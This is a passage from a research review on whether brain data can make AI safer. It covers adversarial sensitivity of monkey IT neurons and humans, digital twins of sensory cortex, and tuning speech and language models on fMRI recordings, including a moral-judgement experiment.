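where $r_i(x)$ is the response to picture $x$, δ the change and $\sigma_i$ how much the response normally varies across pictures. A value of 1 means that the attack typically moves the response by as much as the normal variation between photographs.

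The budget here limits the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 colour values, so changing each one by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, gives an overall size of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1. Guo and Lee's attacks ranged from 1 to 10, so the weaker ones are well below that size.

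The activations of units in an ordinary ResNet-50 changed by more than ten times their normal variation. The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive than those units. The units of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's neurons.

The monkey's true sensitivity is probably higher than measured. The team attacked the networks using their exact weights, with 100 random starts for each picture, but had only an approximate model of the neurons. A better model could reveal larger effects in the monkey, but it would not reduce the effects already found.

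With a change of overall size 2.5, the team could also usually make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its favourite. With a change of size 10, the sites averaged 310 spikes a second, above the 216 for their favourite category. But when 50 people had to say whether two briefly shown pictures were identical, they were right 51% of the time for the smallest changes, of size 1, which is about the same as guessing.

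These results fit the pattern of gains from brain recordings. If IT neurons are much steadier than an ordinary network's units but no steadier than those of an adversarially trained network, matching them should help the ordinary network and add little to the adversarially trained one. However, the evidence comes from only one monkey and 21 sites, and the adversarially trained networks had learned to resist this kind of change, whereas the monkey had not.

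Sensitive neurons also don't imply that a monkey's object recognition is unreliable. Guo and Lee's team offers two ways to reconcile the neurons' sensitivity with how well monkeys seem to see. Monkeys' object recognition may be less robust than people assume, or the brain may correct errors by combining many neurons, either in IT or in an area that reads from it. The second explanation seems plausible, since each attack targeted one site and may have changed responses at other sites much less. The experiment measured only the neurons' responses, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

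### Can small changes fool people?

Researchers can't read the connection weights in a human brain, so they test people with pictures designed to fool networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) chose adversarial examples that fooled many different networks and adjusted the networks' input to imitate the early stages of human vision. When people saw the pictures only briefly, the adversarial changes influenced which category they chose.

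Guo and Lee's team objected that the attack budget was too large for the results to be very informative. An attacker could change each colour value by up to 32/255, which allowed a total change of up to 48.7 in size. Earlier work had shown that above a size of about 20, an attacker can paste another object into the picture.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, by Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who include several of the same researchers, addressed this objection. The team first repeated the brief-viewing test at 32/255 with 38 people. As a control, they turned the same changes upside down, which keeps their size but ruins their effect on a network. People made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the real changes than with the control. Part of this effect may have come from the changes hiding important parts of the picture,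 because the error rate also rose a little when people had unlimited time.

The team then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2/255 and 16/255. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose, for instance, the one that looked more like a cat. Neither answer contradicted what the photograph showed. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants tended to choose the version that the networks scored as more cat-like. On average, they chose it 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the effect grew with the size of the change. The effect persisted when the other version had a mirror image of the same change, so the amount of alteration alone can't explain it.

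This is good evidence that people are sensitive to some of the patterns that fool networks, but weak evidence that they are fragile. A network may confidently call the altered photograph a cat, whereas these participants still saw the original object and showed only a slight bias in a forced choice.

Earlier studies disagreed about how to interpret such choices. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often identify the label a network gave to a strange or altered image. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance. Their criticism applies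 less to Veerabadran's experiments, because both pictures in each pair came from the same photograph.

The image changes that affect people most strongly come from adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks to design small changes that strongly altered what people reported seeing. Changes designed with ordinary networks did not have this effect. Gaziv et al. consider their figures a lower bound on human sensitivity, since the networks only approximate human vision.

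McDonald and colleagues found a reason such attacks might carry over to people when they tried to make image models describe a football as a cube. Against an ordinary model, the successful attack looked like noise and the ball still looked round. Against the most robust model, the attack had to make the ball look like a cube.

Some attacked pictures in the benchmarks may also no longer fit their labels. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures on which the team's best network failed under attack. The raters judged that 727 of them showed too little of the original object for the label to be fair. On 39% of those, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. If people would have correctly classified every test picture the network got right, they would average 90.46% on the whole attacked set, close to the level where the scaling law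 predicts networks will stop improving. Without the 727 unfair pictures, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

On that measure, people are about 17 points ahead of the network. But the comparison favours people, because the attacker designed every picture to fool the network rather than a person. The study also had only three human raters, all from the research team. A fair comparison would attack each side with equal knowledge of its weaknesses, but nobody can attack an individual person that way. Reznik and colleagues mention neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person may have private weaknesses that remain hidden for this reason.

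Theory also gives a reason to expect such weaknesses. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes mistakes on noisy pictures with many dimensions. People do make such mistakes, so the argument applies to them too. It doesn't establish how large the changes must be to fool a classifier, and people still seem to withstand much larger changes than ordinary networks do.

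How to copy this robustness depends on where it comes from. If it comes from the steadiness of individual neurons, a network trained on IT recordings could acquire it, though perhaps only up to the level that adversarial training already reaches. If it depends on how the brain combines many neurons, matching their separate responses could miss it. Guo and Lee's method could help because it records how neurons respond to attacked pictures as well as clean ones, but a network that faithfully copied those responses would also copy the neurons' sensitivity to attacks. To find out whether a monkey still recognises an object when an attack disrupts its neurons' responses, researchers would need to record many more neurons at once, along with the animal's choices.

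## Can a digital twin of a sensory system be built, and how would it help safety?

Guo and Lee's team used a model of a monkey's neurons to design its attacks. A sensory digital twin extends that idea to a whole sensory area. The twin is a network trained to predict how the area's neurons respond to any stimulus, including ones the animal has never seen. Researchers can run millions of images through it, follow its gradients and examine every weight.

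Mineault and colleagues treat twins as an intermediate step. Researchers would first build an accurate twin of, say, the whole primate visual system, then study it to learn how it forms robust representations. So far, researchers have built twins of V1 in mice and macaques and of V4 in macaques, along with models of hearing in rats and ferrets and of the macaque's sense of body position.

### How a twin predicts a neuron's response

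The training data are pairs: a picture or film clip, and the activity of each recorded neuron while the animal watched it. Most twins have two main parts. The core, usually a convolutional network, turns the picture into a set of features that all the neurons share. The readout holds a separate set of weights for each neuron and combines the features into a predicted response:

$$\hat r_n(x) = g\left(w_n \cdot \phi(x)_{p_n} + b_n\right)$$

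Here $\phi(x)_{p_n}$ is the core's output at $p_n$, the spot in the picture that neuron $n$ responds to, $w_n$ and $b_n$ are the neuron's own weights and constant, and $g$ keeps the prediction from going negative. Suppose the core has three features, whose values at the neuron's spot are 2 (vertical edge), 0.5 (horizontal edge) and 1 (brightness). A neuron with weights of 1.5, 0 and −0.5 and a constant of 0 has a predicted response of 2.5.

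Training adjusts the core and all the readouts together. The usual loss, $\hat r - r\log\hat r$ for a predicted response $\hat r$ and a recorded response $r$, comes from the Poisson distribution. It is smallest when the two are equal, and a given error increases it more when the recorded response is close to zero.

Some researchers avoid most of this work by taking the core from a network that already classifies images and fitting only the readouts. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* (2024) distinguishes this "task-driven" method from the "data-driven" one, which learns the core from recordings and had produced the best model for mice. The difference matters for safety because only a data-driven core can show what the recordings themselves contribute. Guo and Lee's model was task-driven and started from an adversarially trained classifier, so any robustness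 it had came largely from adversarial training.

Twins are hard to score because neurons are noisy. Researchers therefore report the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE), which leaves out the part of a response that changes from one showing of a picture to the next:

$$\text{FEVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(r-\hat r)^2\right] - v}{\mathrm{Var}(r) - v}$$

If a neuron's responses have a variance of 10 and the noise $v$ accounts for 6 of it, even a perfect model has an average squared error of 6. A model with an error of 7 fails to explain 1 of the 4 units of predictable variance, so it scores 0.75.

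### A model of mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the data-driven method in mice, reported in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice watching natural films. They trained one shared core on data from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas and more than 900 minutes of film.

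The model has two further parts. One uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position, and the other uses running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert the mouse is. Removing either part lowered accuracy by only 2% to 3%, while replacing the Poisson loss with ordinary squared error lowered it by almost 10%.

The team then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of film from each. They also trained a complete model from scratch on each mouse for comparison. They scored both kinds of model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for noise, and took the median over neurons. The models trained from scratch needed more than an hour of data to pass 0.65 on new films in every mouse, while the models with the shared core needed less than half an hour.

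The twin also had to predict responses to still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, directional noise and fields of moving dots, although no part of it had trained on these kinds of stimulus. The shared core improved its predictions for all of them. For drifting stripes, the twin needed 16 minutes of training film to reach a correlation of 0.55, compared with more than an hour without the core.

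Physiologists have long measured the angle of edge or stripe that each V1 neuron prefers, and Wang and colleagues tested whether the twin could replace these experiments. They compared the preferred angles of about 30,000 real neurons with those of their simulated counterparts. The angles typically differed by 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, and by 7 degrees under a looser cut-off that included 43% of neurons.

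They also applied the core to a mouse whose brain tissue other researchers had sliced and mapped under an electron microscope. Each neuron's 512 readout weights predicted which of four visual areas it belonged to with 68% accuracy (guessing gives 25%) and which of 11 anatomical types it was with 32% accuracy (guessing gives 9%). The weights therefore carry some information about a neuron's physical form, even though the model received no anatomical data.

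These results are good, but the twin is still far from complete. Squaring a noise-corrected correlation gives a rough FEVE, so a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to a FEVE of about 0.42. In the mapped mouse, the median correlations for individual recording sessions ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 with the shared core, or FEVEs of about 0.34 to 0.58. The roadmap's target is a FEVE of 0.8, which needs a correlation of about 0.89.

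### Showing the animal images designed on its twin

A model can predict responses to ordinary pictures for the wrong reasons, so neuroscientists also test twins in a closed loop. They record some neurons, train a twin on the recordings, and search for the picture that the twin predicts will excite a particular neuron most. The search resembles a PGD attack, except that each step changes the pixels to raise the neuron's predicted response instead of a classifier's loss. Then they present the picture and record the same neuron's response.

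In 2019, Edgar Walker, Andreas Tolias and colleagues used a model of mouse V1 to design pictures that should strongly excite particular neurons, then showed those pictures to the mice, a method they called an inception loop. The designed pictures drove the neurons better than control pictures did, and many contained more complicated shapes than the striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for V1. In the same year, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a task-driven model to design pictures that made V4 sites in macaques fire more than natural pictures had. Both experiments show that a model's predictions can hold for pictures well outside its training set.

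Closed-loop tests can also distinguish between models that look equally good. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment in which leading models appeared to predict monkeys' brain activity equally well, but differed in how well researchers could use them to design images that would set a neuron's firing precisely. The 2025 paper on the mouse model reports that Wang's team tested it on films, photographs and standard patterns, but reports no tests on images designed with the model itself.

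Guo and Lee's experiment on monkey IT also used a closed loop, and its attacks grew stronger as the team retrained the model on the neurons' responses. Training only on ordinary pictures had evidently left the model unable to capture many of the small changes the neurons were sensitive to, and those are the changes that matter for robustness.

### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies and found that accuracy rises with recording time $t$ along an S-shaped curve:

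$$\text{FEVE} = \sigma\left(a\log t + c\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

They extended the curves to a FEVE of 0.8 and estimated that reaching it would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. A session with Neuropixels probes, which record many neurons at once, lasts 3 to 4 hours at most. One session is therefore long enough for macaque V1, but V4 would need implants that stay in place or a way to find the same neurons again on later days.

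The estimates are for favourable conditions, since almost all the studies used still photographs and tested the models on the same kind of picture they had trained on. The studies also processed their data differently from one another, and Mineault's team had to convert some of the scores. Films should take longer than photographs, because a neuron's response to a film also depends on timing.

The curve has a simple explanation. If the core is already correct, fitting a readout is ordinary regression: estimate $M$ weights from $N$ noisy observations. Mineault and colleagues derive

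$$\text{FEVE} \approx \frac{N}{N + Mv} = \sigma\left(\ln N - \ln M - \ln v\right)$$

where $v$ is now the noise variance relative to the signal. With 100 weights and noise four times as large as the signal, 400 observations give a FEVE of 0.5 and 1,600 give 0.8.

Learning the core is much harder. A wrong core puts a ceiling on every neuron's score, however long the recording, so the full law multiplies the readout's curve by the core's ceiling, $R^2_{\text{core}}$:

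$$\text{FEVE} = R^2_{\text{core}}\;\sigma\left(a\log t + b\log R^2_{\text{core}} + c\right), \qquad R^2_{\text{core}} = \sigma\left(a_{\text{core}}\log(t \times \text{neurons}) + c_{\text{core}}\right)$$

Mineault's team fitted this to a 2021 study of mouse V1 by Konstantin Lurz and colleagues and found slopes of $a = 1.13$ for the readout and $a_{\text{core}} = 0.15$ for the core.

We can convert the slope $a$ into an amount of data by rewriting the S-curve as odds. The ratio FEVE/(1 − FEVE) grows in proportion to $t^a$, so going from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises the odds from 1 to 4, takes $4^{1/a}$ times the data. This assumes natural logarithms. The roadmap does not give the base for its fits, but its derivation for regression only works with natural logarithms and predicts a slope of exactly 1, close to the fitted 1.13. With base-10 logarithms, the predicted slope would be 2.3, and the core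 would need 1.7 billion times the data instead of the figure below.

| Improvement in the score | Extra data for the readout | Extra data for the core |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.4 times | 15 times |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2.1 times | 280 times |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 3.4 times | 10,000 times |

Data for the core means recording time multiplied by the number of neurons, so a factor of 10,000 could be 100 times as many neurons, each recorded for 100 times as long. This factor is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Because the slope is rounded to 0.15, the factor could be anywhere between about 7,700 and 14,000, and the fit comes from one study of one brain area with one family of networks. A better-designed core could learn faster.

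The estimates of 3, 8 and 26 hours would also be too low if the core's ceiling were below 1, because the curves behind them rise towards 1. With a ceiling of 0.9, the readout would have to reach 0.89 for the product to be 0.8, which on the fitted slope takes nearly twice as much recording. With a ceiling of 0.75, no amount of recording from a neuron would bring the product to 0.8.

On the other hand, researchers only have to train a core once. They can pool recordings from many animals and laboratories, as Wang's team did with its eight mice, and each new animal then needs only a readout. Mineault and colleagues conclude that sessions of two to three hours are enough for good models of single neurons in mouse and macaque visual areas, provided the core comes from many sessions and animals. That seems right for moderate accuracy in early areas, but the slope of 0.15 is discouraging for a core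 good enough to stand in for the visual system.

### What a twin could do for safety

An AI agent acting among people has to anticipate how they will see and hear what it does, and a digital twin of the human senses could predict this. Macaque neurons are an imperfect substitute for human ones, but surgeons rarely place electrodes in human visual cortex. Mineault and colleagues suggest pretraining the twin on macaque recordings and then fine-tuning it on non-invasive human recordings. They think this is more feasible than training on fMRI alone, since very different models can explain fMRI data equally well.

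In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, which *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents as a digital twin of human neural activity that predicts the brain's response to almost any sight or sound. According to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, its predictions correlate at about 0.4 with the group's responses in its cleanest fMRI data set. They match a new group's average response better than most of its members' own responses do. The model also reproduced, at least qualitatively, classic experiments that locate the brain regions for faces, places and written words. However, TRIBE v2 predicts blood flow, and nobody has yet shown that it can predict what a person will report seeing, which an AI agent would need.

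A twin could also pass robust features to other networks. The small predictors that cleaned up the mouse and monkey recordings for Li's and Safarani's classifiers were twins in this sense, and researchers have tested this use only with them. A more direct test would be to train a network on neural data at scale and then subject it to adversarial attacks. When Mineault and colleagues revised the roadmap in April 2025, they knew of nobody who had tried this. Wang's team tested its model on many new kinds of stimulus, but not on adversarial images.

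It is unclear what such a test would find. In Safarani's simulation, one network did gain robustness from another network's responses to clean pictures. But two networks can agree on every ordinary picture and still respond differently to slightly altered ones. Small changes usually fool convolutional networks like the twin's core, so a twin of a robust brain area could easily be fragile.

Researchers would need to measure separately how much a small attack changes the twin's predictions and whether it changes the real neurons' responses as predicted. If only the twin's predictions changed, the twin would have failed to copy the brain's robustness. If the neurons' responses changed in the same way, the twin would be accurate, but the neurons themselves would be sensitive to the attack, as Guo and Lee's monkey neurons partly were. The roadmap recommends recording neural responses to adversarial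 images in a closed loop, training twins on them, and comparing the result with the best existing defences.

The most ambitious use of a twin is to find out how robustness arises. Because a twin is an artificial network, researchers can study it with the methods they use to interpret AI models, such as switching off parts of it or tracing which features feed into which. They have already used twins to study how visual neurons change their preferences with the animal's state, how they combine a detail with its surroundings, and which changes to a picture leave a neuron's response the same. This last question is closely related to robustness, since a robust neuron's response stays the same when irrelevant details change. But nobody has yet built a mechanism found in a twin into a classifier and shown that the classifier resists strong attacks.

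### Does predicting the brain explain it?

Reverse-engineering only works if a model that predicts the brain can also be understood, and neuroscientists disagree about whether it can. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in training large networks on brain data, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink are among those that released or began such models in 2026. On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, of the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, the roadmap's lead author. They disagreed about whether successful prediction will help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body as well.

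Sceptics mainly worry that the model is as hard to understand as the brain. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). An essay in The Transmitter, *Why neural foundation models work*, makes the point using Newton's laws, which explain in a few sentences why someone on a spinning chair speeds up by pulling in their arms and legs. A network with a vast number of parameters may have no such short description, and could predict very well without improving anyone's understanding.

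Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, grants that nobody built these models to explain the brain, but argues that researchers can use them as biologists use flies and mice, altering them and observing the effects. Researchers can also repeat any intervention on an artificial network exactly and undo it afterwards, which they can't do with a fly.

How much this matters for safety depends on how the twin is used. A twin that predicts people's perception, or supplies clean targets for training a classifier, is useful if its predictions are accurate, even if nobody understands how it works. Finding the source of robustness requires a twin that explains how the brain works, and the evidence that twins can do this is mixed. The mouse model's readout weights predict a neuron's anatomical type, which suggests the model has captured something real about the cortex.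 But those weights describe what a neuron responds to, and any brain-like mechanism would be in the model's core. The Kempner experiment shows that models can reach similar accuracy by different means, so a mechanism found in one twin may not be the brain's.

One remedy is to look for stimuli on which the models disagree and measure how the brain responds to them. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses this approach in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Adversarial images would be an obvious choice, because models that agree on photographs often disagree on adversarial images.

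### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The largest new attempt at a human twin began on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, about 140 hours each. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary are funding the project, with a further gift from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford declined to say how much they gave.

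The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding another domain of mental function to one model. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The team will scan each person with two methods. High-field fMRI locates activity to about a millimetre but blurs it in time, while a wearable helmet that measures the magnetic fields of active neurons tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it poorly.

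The project depends on what the institute calls the super-resolution hypothesis, which is that a model forced to match both kinds of recording and the person's behaviour will describe brain activity in more detail than either recording does, rivalling electrodes inside the skull. Mineault and colleagues' doubt about fMRI applies here, since many different models may fit blurred data equally well. Adding precise timing and behaviour should rule out some of these models, but it is unclear whether it rules out enough. A good test would be to compare the model's predictions with recordings from patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons.

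The project's stated aims are neuroscience and medicine, not AI safety. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) quotes Daniel Yamins, one of the project's leaders, asking where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased to a healthy state. To answer that question, a model would have to predict the effects of interventions as well as responses to pictures and sounds. Reverse-engineering also requires such a model. Stanford promises to release the models and share the data, with controlled access where necessary, so safety researchers could run their own tests. It plans to test the models on conditions left out of training and on other groups' data, and to compare them with simpler models, but its outline does not mention adversarial images. On 11 November the team was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit its first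 participants.

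## Does tuning language models on brain recordings make them safer?

Nobody has yet shown that tuning language models on brain recordings makes them safer. Researchers have tuned speech and language models on fMRI recordings and made them better at some language tasks, but the one team that tested moral judgement, which is much closer to safety, found no benefit. The case for continuing depends on recordings containing information that people's answers leave out.

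### What a recording could add to an answer

Language models learn about human preferences mostly from people's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. The model learns which answers people choose but not how people make the choice. It may find a shortcut that gives the same answers in familiar cases but fails badly in new ones.

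Process supervision is meant to prevent this by training a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. It has improved mathematical reasoning in language models, but good examples of the steps are slow and expensive to write. Mineault and colleagues suggest brain-informed process supervision, which means taking the examples from brain activity. Suppose two people both say that a driver who hit a cyclist did nothing wrong, one because the driver could not have seen the cyclist and the other because the driver is a friend. Their brain activity while deciding might differ even though they gave the same answer.

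According to the roadmap, recordings will probably help most where people's answers are hard to collect or easy to fake. People find it difficult to label complex emotions or long-term decisions, and cannot easily explain how they avoid an accident or sense that a conversation is going badly. Researchers may also care about states that people would hide, such as malice or a wish to flatter.

The simplest way to use recordings is to train a model to match brain activity while it processes the same words a person heard or read. The roadmap also describes a more ambitious version, in which a reasoning model would produce hidden "brain tokens" that imitate a person's thinking and then base its answer on them. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes something similar, recording people's brains while they work through each step of a problem. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) ran the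 closest experiment, in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*. They used fMRI from people doing deductive reasoning and report that these signals can directly improve a language model's internal representations. However, a computer can check the answers to deductive problems, so deduction needs brain data less than moral judgement does.

### Tuning a speech model on people listening to stories

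Most later work builds on brain-tuning, which Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) applied to three speech models in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*. The models were Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes sound, each with about 90 million weights. The brain recordings came from a public data set in which eight people each listened to 6.4 hours of radio programme stories, 27 in all, while an fMRI scanner took an image every two seconds.

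The team cut the audio into 16-second windows and paired them with the brain images, allowing for the roughly ten seconds over which blood flow responds to a sound. A model turns each window into a series of output lists $o_1, \dots, o_N$. The team averaged these and added one layer of weights $W$ to predict the brain's response $y$:

$$\hat y = W\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i\right) + b, \qquad L = \lVert \hat y - y \rVert^2$$

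Here $y$ covers 30,000 to 50,000 voxels, the small blocks of tissue that the scanner measures, in the areas that process sound and language. The team kept only voxels that responded consistently when a person heard the same story again. Training lowered the error $L$ by adjusting both $W$ and the model's transformer layers. The team tuned a separate copy of each model for each listener, then discarded the brain-prediction layer and tested the rest of the model.

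Brain-tuning made Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT about 30% better at predicting new recordings from the brain's language areas, but did not significantly improve Whisper's predictions. All three models came to rely less on simple properties of sound, such as which pairs of speech sounds occur, when predicting those recordings. They also did better on five of six tasks, including recognising single words and identifying the intent of a spoken command. Two of the three got slightly worse at the sixth task, recognising emotion.

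Replacing the recordings with other targets, as researchers had done for vision networks, helps to show what the brain data contributed.

| Training target | Result on language tasks |
|---|---|
| fMRI responses to the wrong parts of the stories | Generally worse than the untuned model |
| None; more of the usual training, on the story audio | About the same as the untuned model |
| Responses of a speech model nine times larger | As good as the untuned model or better, but generally behind brain-tuning |
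| Responses of the text model Llama 2 | Slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most |

The first two controls are good evidence that the gain depends on matching the recordings to the sounds, and does not come from extra training on audio. The Llama 2 result is less encouraging, because if brain-tuning works by giving a speech model some knowledge of meaning, a text model can supply the same knowledge without brain recordings.

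The two tasks with the largest gains are also only loosely connected to meaning. In one, the model identifies which speech sounds occur in a clip. In the other, it sorts sentences from a speech collection into three types, such as those chosen to bring out a speaker's dialect. Moussa and colleagues treat these as tests of meaning because tuning on text models improves performance on them, which is indirect evidence. Brain-tuning also helped with understanding spoken commands, a more natural test of meaning.

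Later work has made the method more efficient. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, tuned a single model on three people who had each listened for about 16 hours. For people whose recordings were not used in tuning, the model needed about a fifth of the usual fMRI data to match the untuned model's predictions. With all the data, its predictions were up to 50% better. It also predicted the brain recordings of 16 people from another data set who heard a different story. On the speech-sound and sentence-type tasks, its gains grew with more recordings until they matched those from tuning on Llama 2, but the paper does not report larger gains.

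*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that language models tuned on fMRI also became better at predicting recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, so they learned something about how the brain handles language as well as any quirks of the scanner. Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) tuned text models on brain recordings of bilingual people reading stories in English and Chinese (*Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*). The tuned models beat the untuned ones on most tasks in several languages, including some that the readers did not know well.

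All of these gains are in capability. The roadmap favors methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, and understanding speech better could make a model more or less safe. The gains may also matter less for large systems, since Moussa and colleagues found that the improvement from a fixed amount of brain data shrank as speech models grew.

### The experiment on moral judgement

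*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether tuning language models on brain recordings makes them safer. It used recordings from a 2013 study by Jorie Koster-Hale and colleagues, who scanned people reading short stories about harmful, impure or neutral acts, some intentional and some accidental. The participants rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 1 to 4.

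Karpov's team used four models from the BERT family, which classify text instead of writing it. They trained some copies on the everyday moral judgements section of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions. They trained other copies on ETHICS and on predicting the fMRI responses, which they had condensed to 1,024 values per image. The table gives average accuracy on the ETHICS test questions.

| Model | Weights | ETHICS only | ETHICS and fMRI |
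|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108 million | 58.3% (7 runs) | 57.0% (35 runs) |
| BERT-large | 333 million | 59.2% (16 runs) | 62.0% (28 runs) |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 79.0% (18 runs) | 80.6% (4 runs) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 864 million | 64.1% (3 runs) | 52.9% (9 runs) |

Two models did slightly better with brain data and two did worse. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs, with BERT-large with fMRI ranging from about 49% to 79%. On a harder set of questions, RoBERTa-large scored 66.1% with fMRI and 65.7% without. Training on the fMRI data alone did not help either.

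Mineault and colleagues suggest that Karpov's team had too little data. That is plausible, because the speech models also gained less from fewer recordings, and the roadmap recommends at least tens of hours per person. But the tuning also failed at an earlier stage, because it did not significantly improve how well each model's internal activity predicted held-out brain responses. DeBERTa's correlation went from 0.271 to 0.273 and RoBERTa's fell from 0.173 to 0.156. The models predicted responses in areas linked to moral reasoning no better than in visual areas, which the team had included as a control. Since the models never became more brain-like, we cannot tell from this experiment whether a more brain-like model would judge better.

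More data might not fix this. Most of the activity in a scan of someone reading a story relates to reading, and a penalty spread over 1,024 values gives little weight to the few that might reflect a moral judgement. The team's most accurate models used one image per story, taken near its end, which captures very little of how someone reached a decision. The recordings may also hold no moral information beyond the verdict, and the ETHICS labels already give the model a verdict without the noise.

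The benchmark is a limited test of safety. It checks whether a classifier agrees with people about which acts are wrong, but an AI system could identify those acts correctly and still do them. Brain-informed process supervision is supposed to improve judgement in unfamiliar situations, and testing that would require situations unlike those in training.

### Making a model less brain-like on purpose

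Another way to test whether resemblance to the brain matters is to remove it. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) did this with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. They used fMRI from eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book and six people reading radio stories.

Each model had two output layers, one for its usual task of predicting words and one for predicting brain responses. Normally, training would adjust the shared layers beneath them to improve both predictions. Merlin and Toneva reversed the sign of the adjustments coming from the brain-prediction layer, so the shared layers learned to make brain prediction as hard as possible while still predicting words. For comparison, they put other copies of the models through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order, which removed nothing specific to the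 brain from those copies.

The researchers then gave both versions more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other language skills, counting a win only when one version was significantly better. The less brain-like models won less often overall, with the clearest losses in grammar and meaning. The effect was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on one data set (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the other, where the procedure had removed less of the resemblance. Merlin and Toneva also tuned models toward the recordings. These models beat the shuffled-image models in every setting, but did worse than the original untuned models in some.

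Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is important for language ability, but a weaker reading fits their results equally well. A language model predicts brain activity partly because the model and the brain both respond to the meaning and structure of words, so erasing whatever predicts brain activity also erases some of the model's knowledge of meaning and structure. The model would then do worse on language tests even if matching the brain had no benefit of its own. The experiment did not test honesty, refusal of harmful requests or any other safety property.

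Resemblance to the brain can also come from ordinary training. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw et al., 2023) found that training language models to follow instructions, without any brain data, made them better at predicting brain responses. Some of the apparent resemblance may not be real. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter controls to a set of language-model results and found that the controls could explain every apparent match.

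### Asking people instead

The main alternative to brain data is richer data on behaviour. In vision, researchers have collected people's similarity judgements, often by showing three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Someone who sees a cat, a dog and a lorry will pick the lorry, which shows that cats and dogs are more alike, something the labels alone do not show.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues turned such judgements into a training method in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025). They first trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's choices. They then ran it on a much larger number of ImageNet pictures and used its outputs to tune large general-purpose vision models, much as Li's team had used its model of mouse neurons.

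According to the roadmap, the tuned models agreed better with people, learned new categories from fewer examples, and performed better on pictures unlike those in their training set. Google DeepMind (2025), where some of the work took place, also reports that the method made models more robust and better at generalising. Robustness here means handling unfamiliar pictures, which is different from resisting an attacker.

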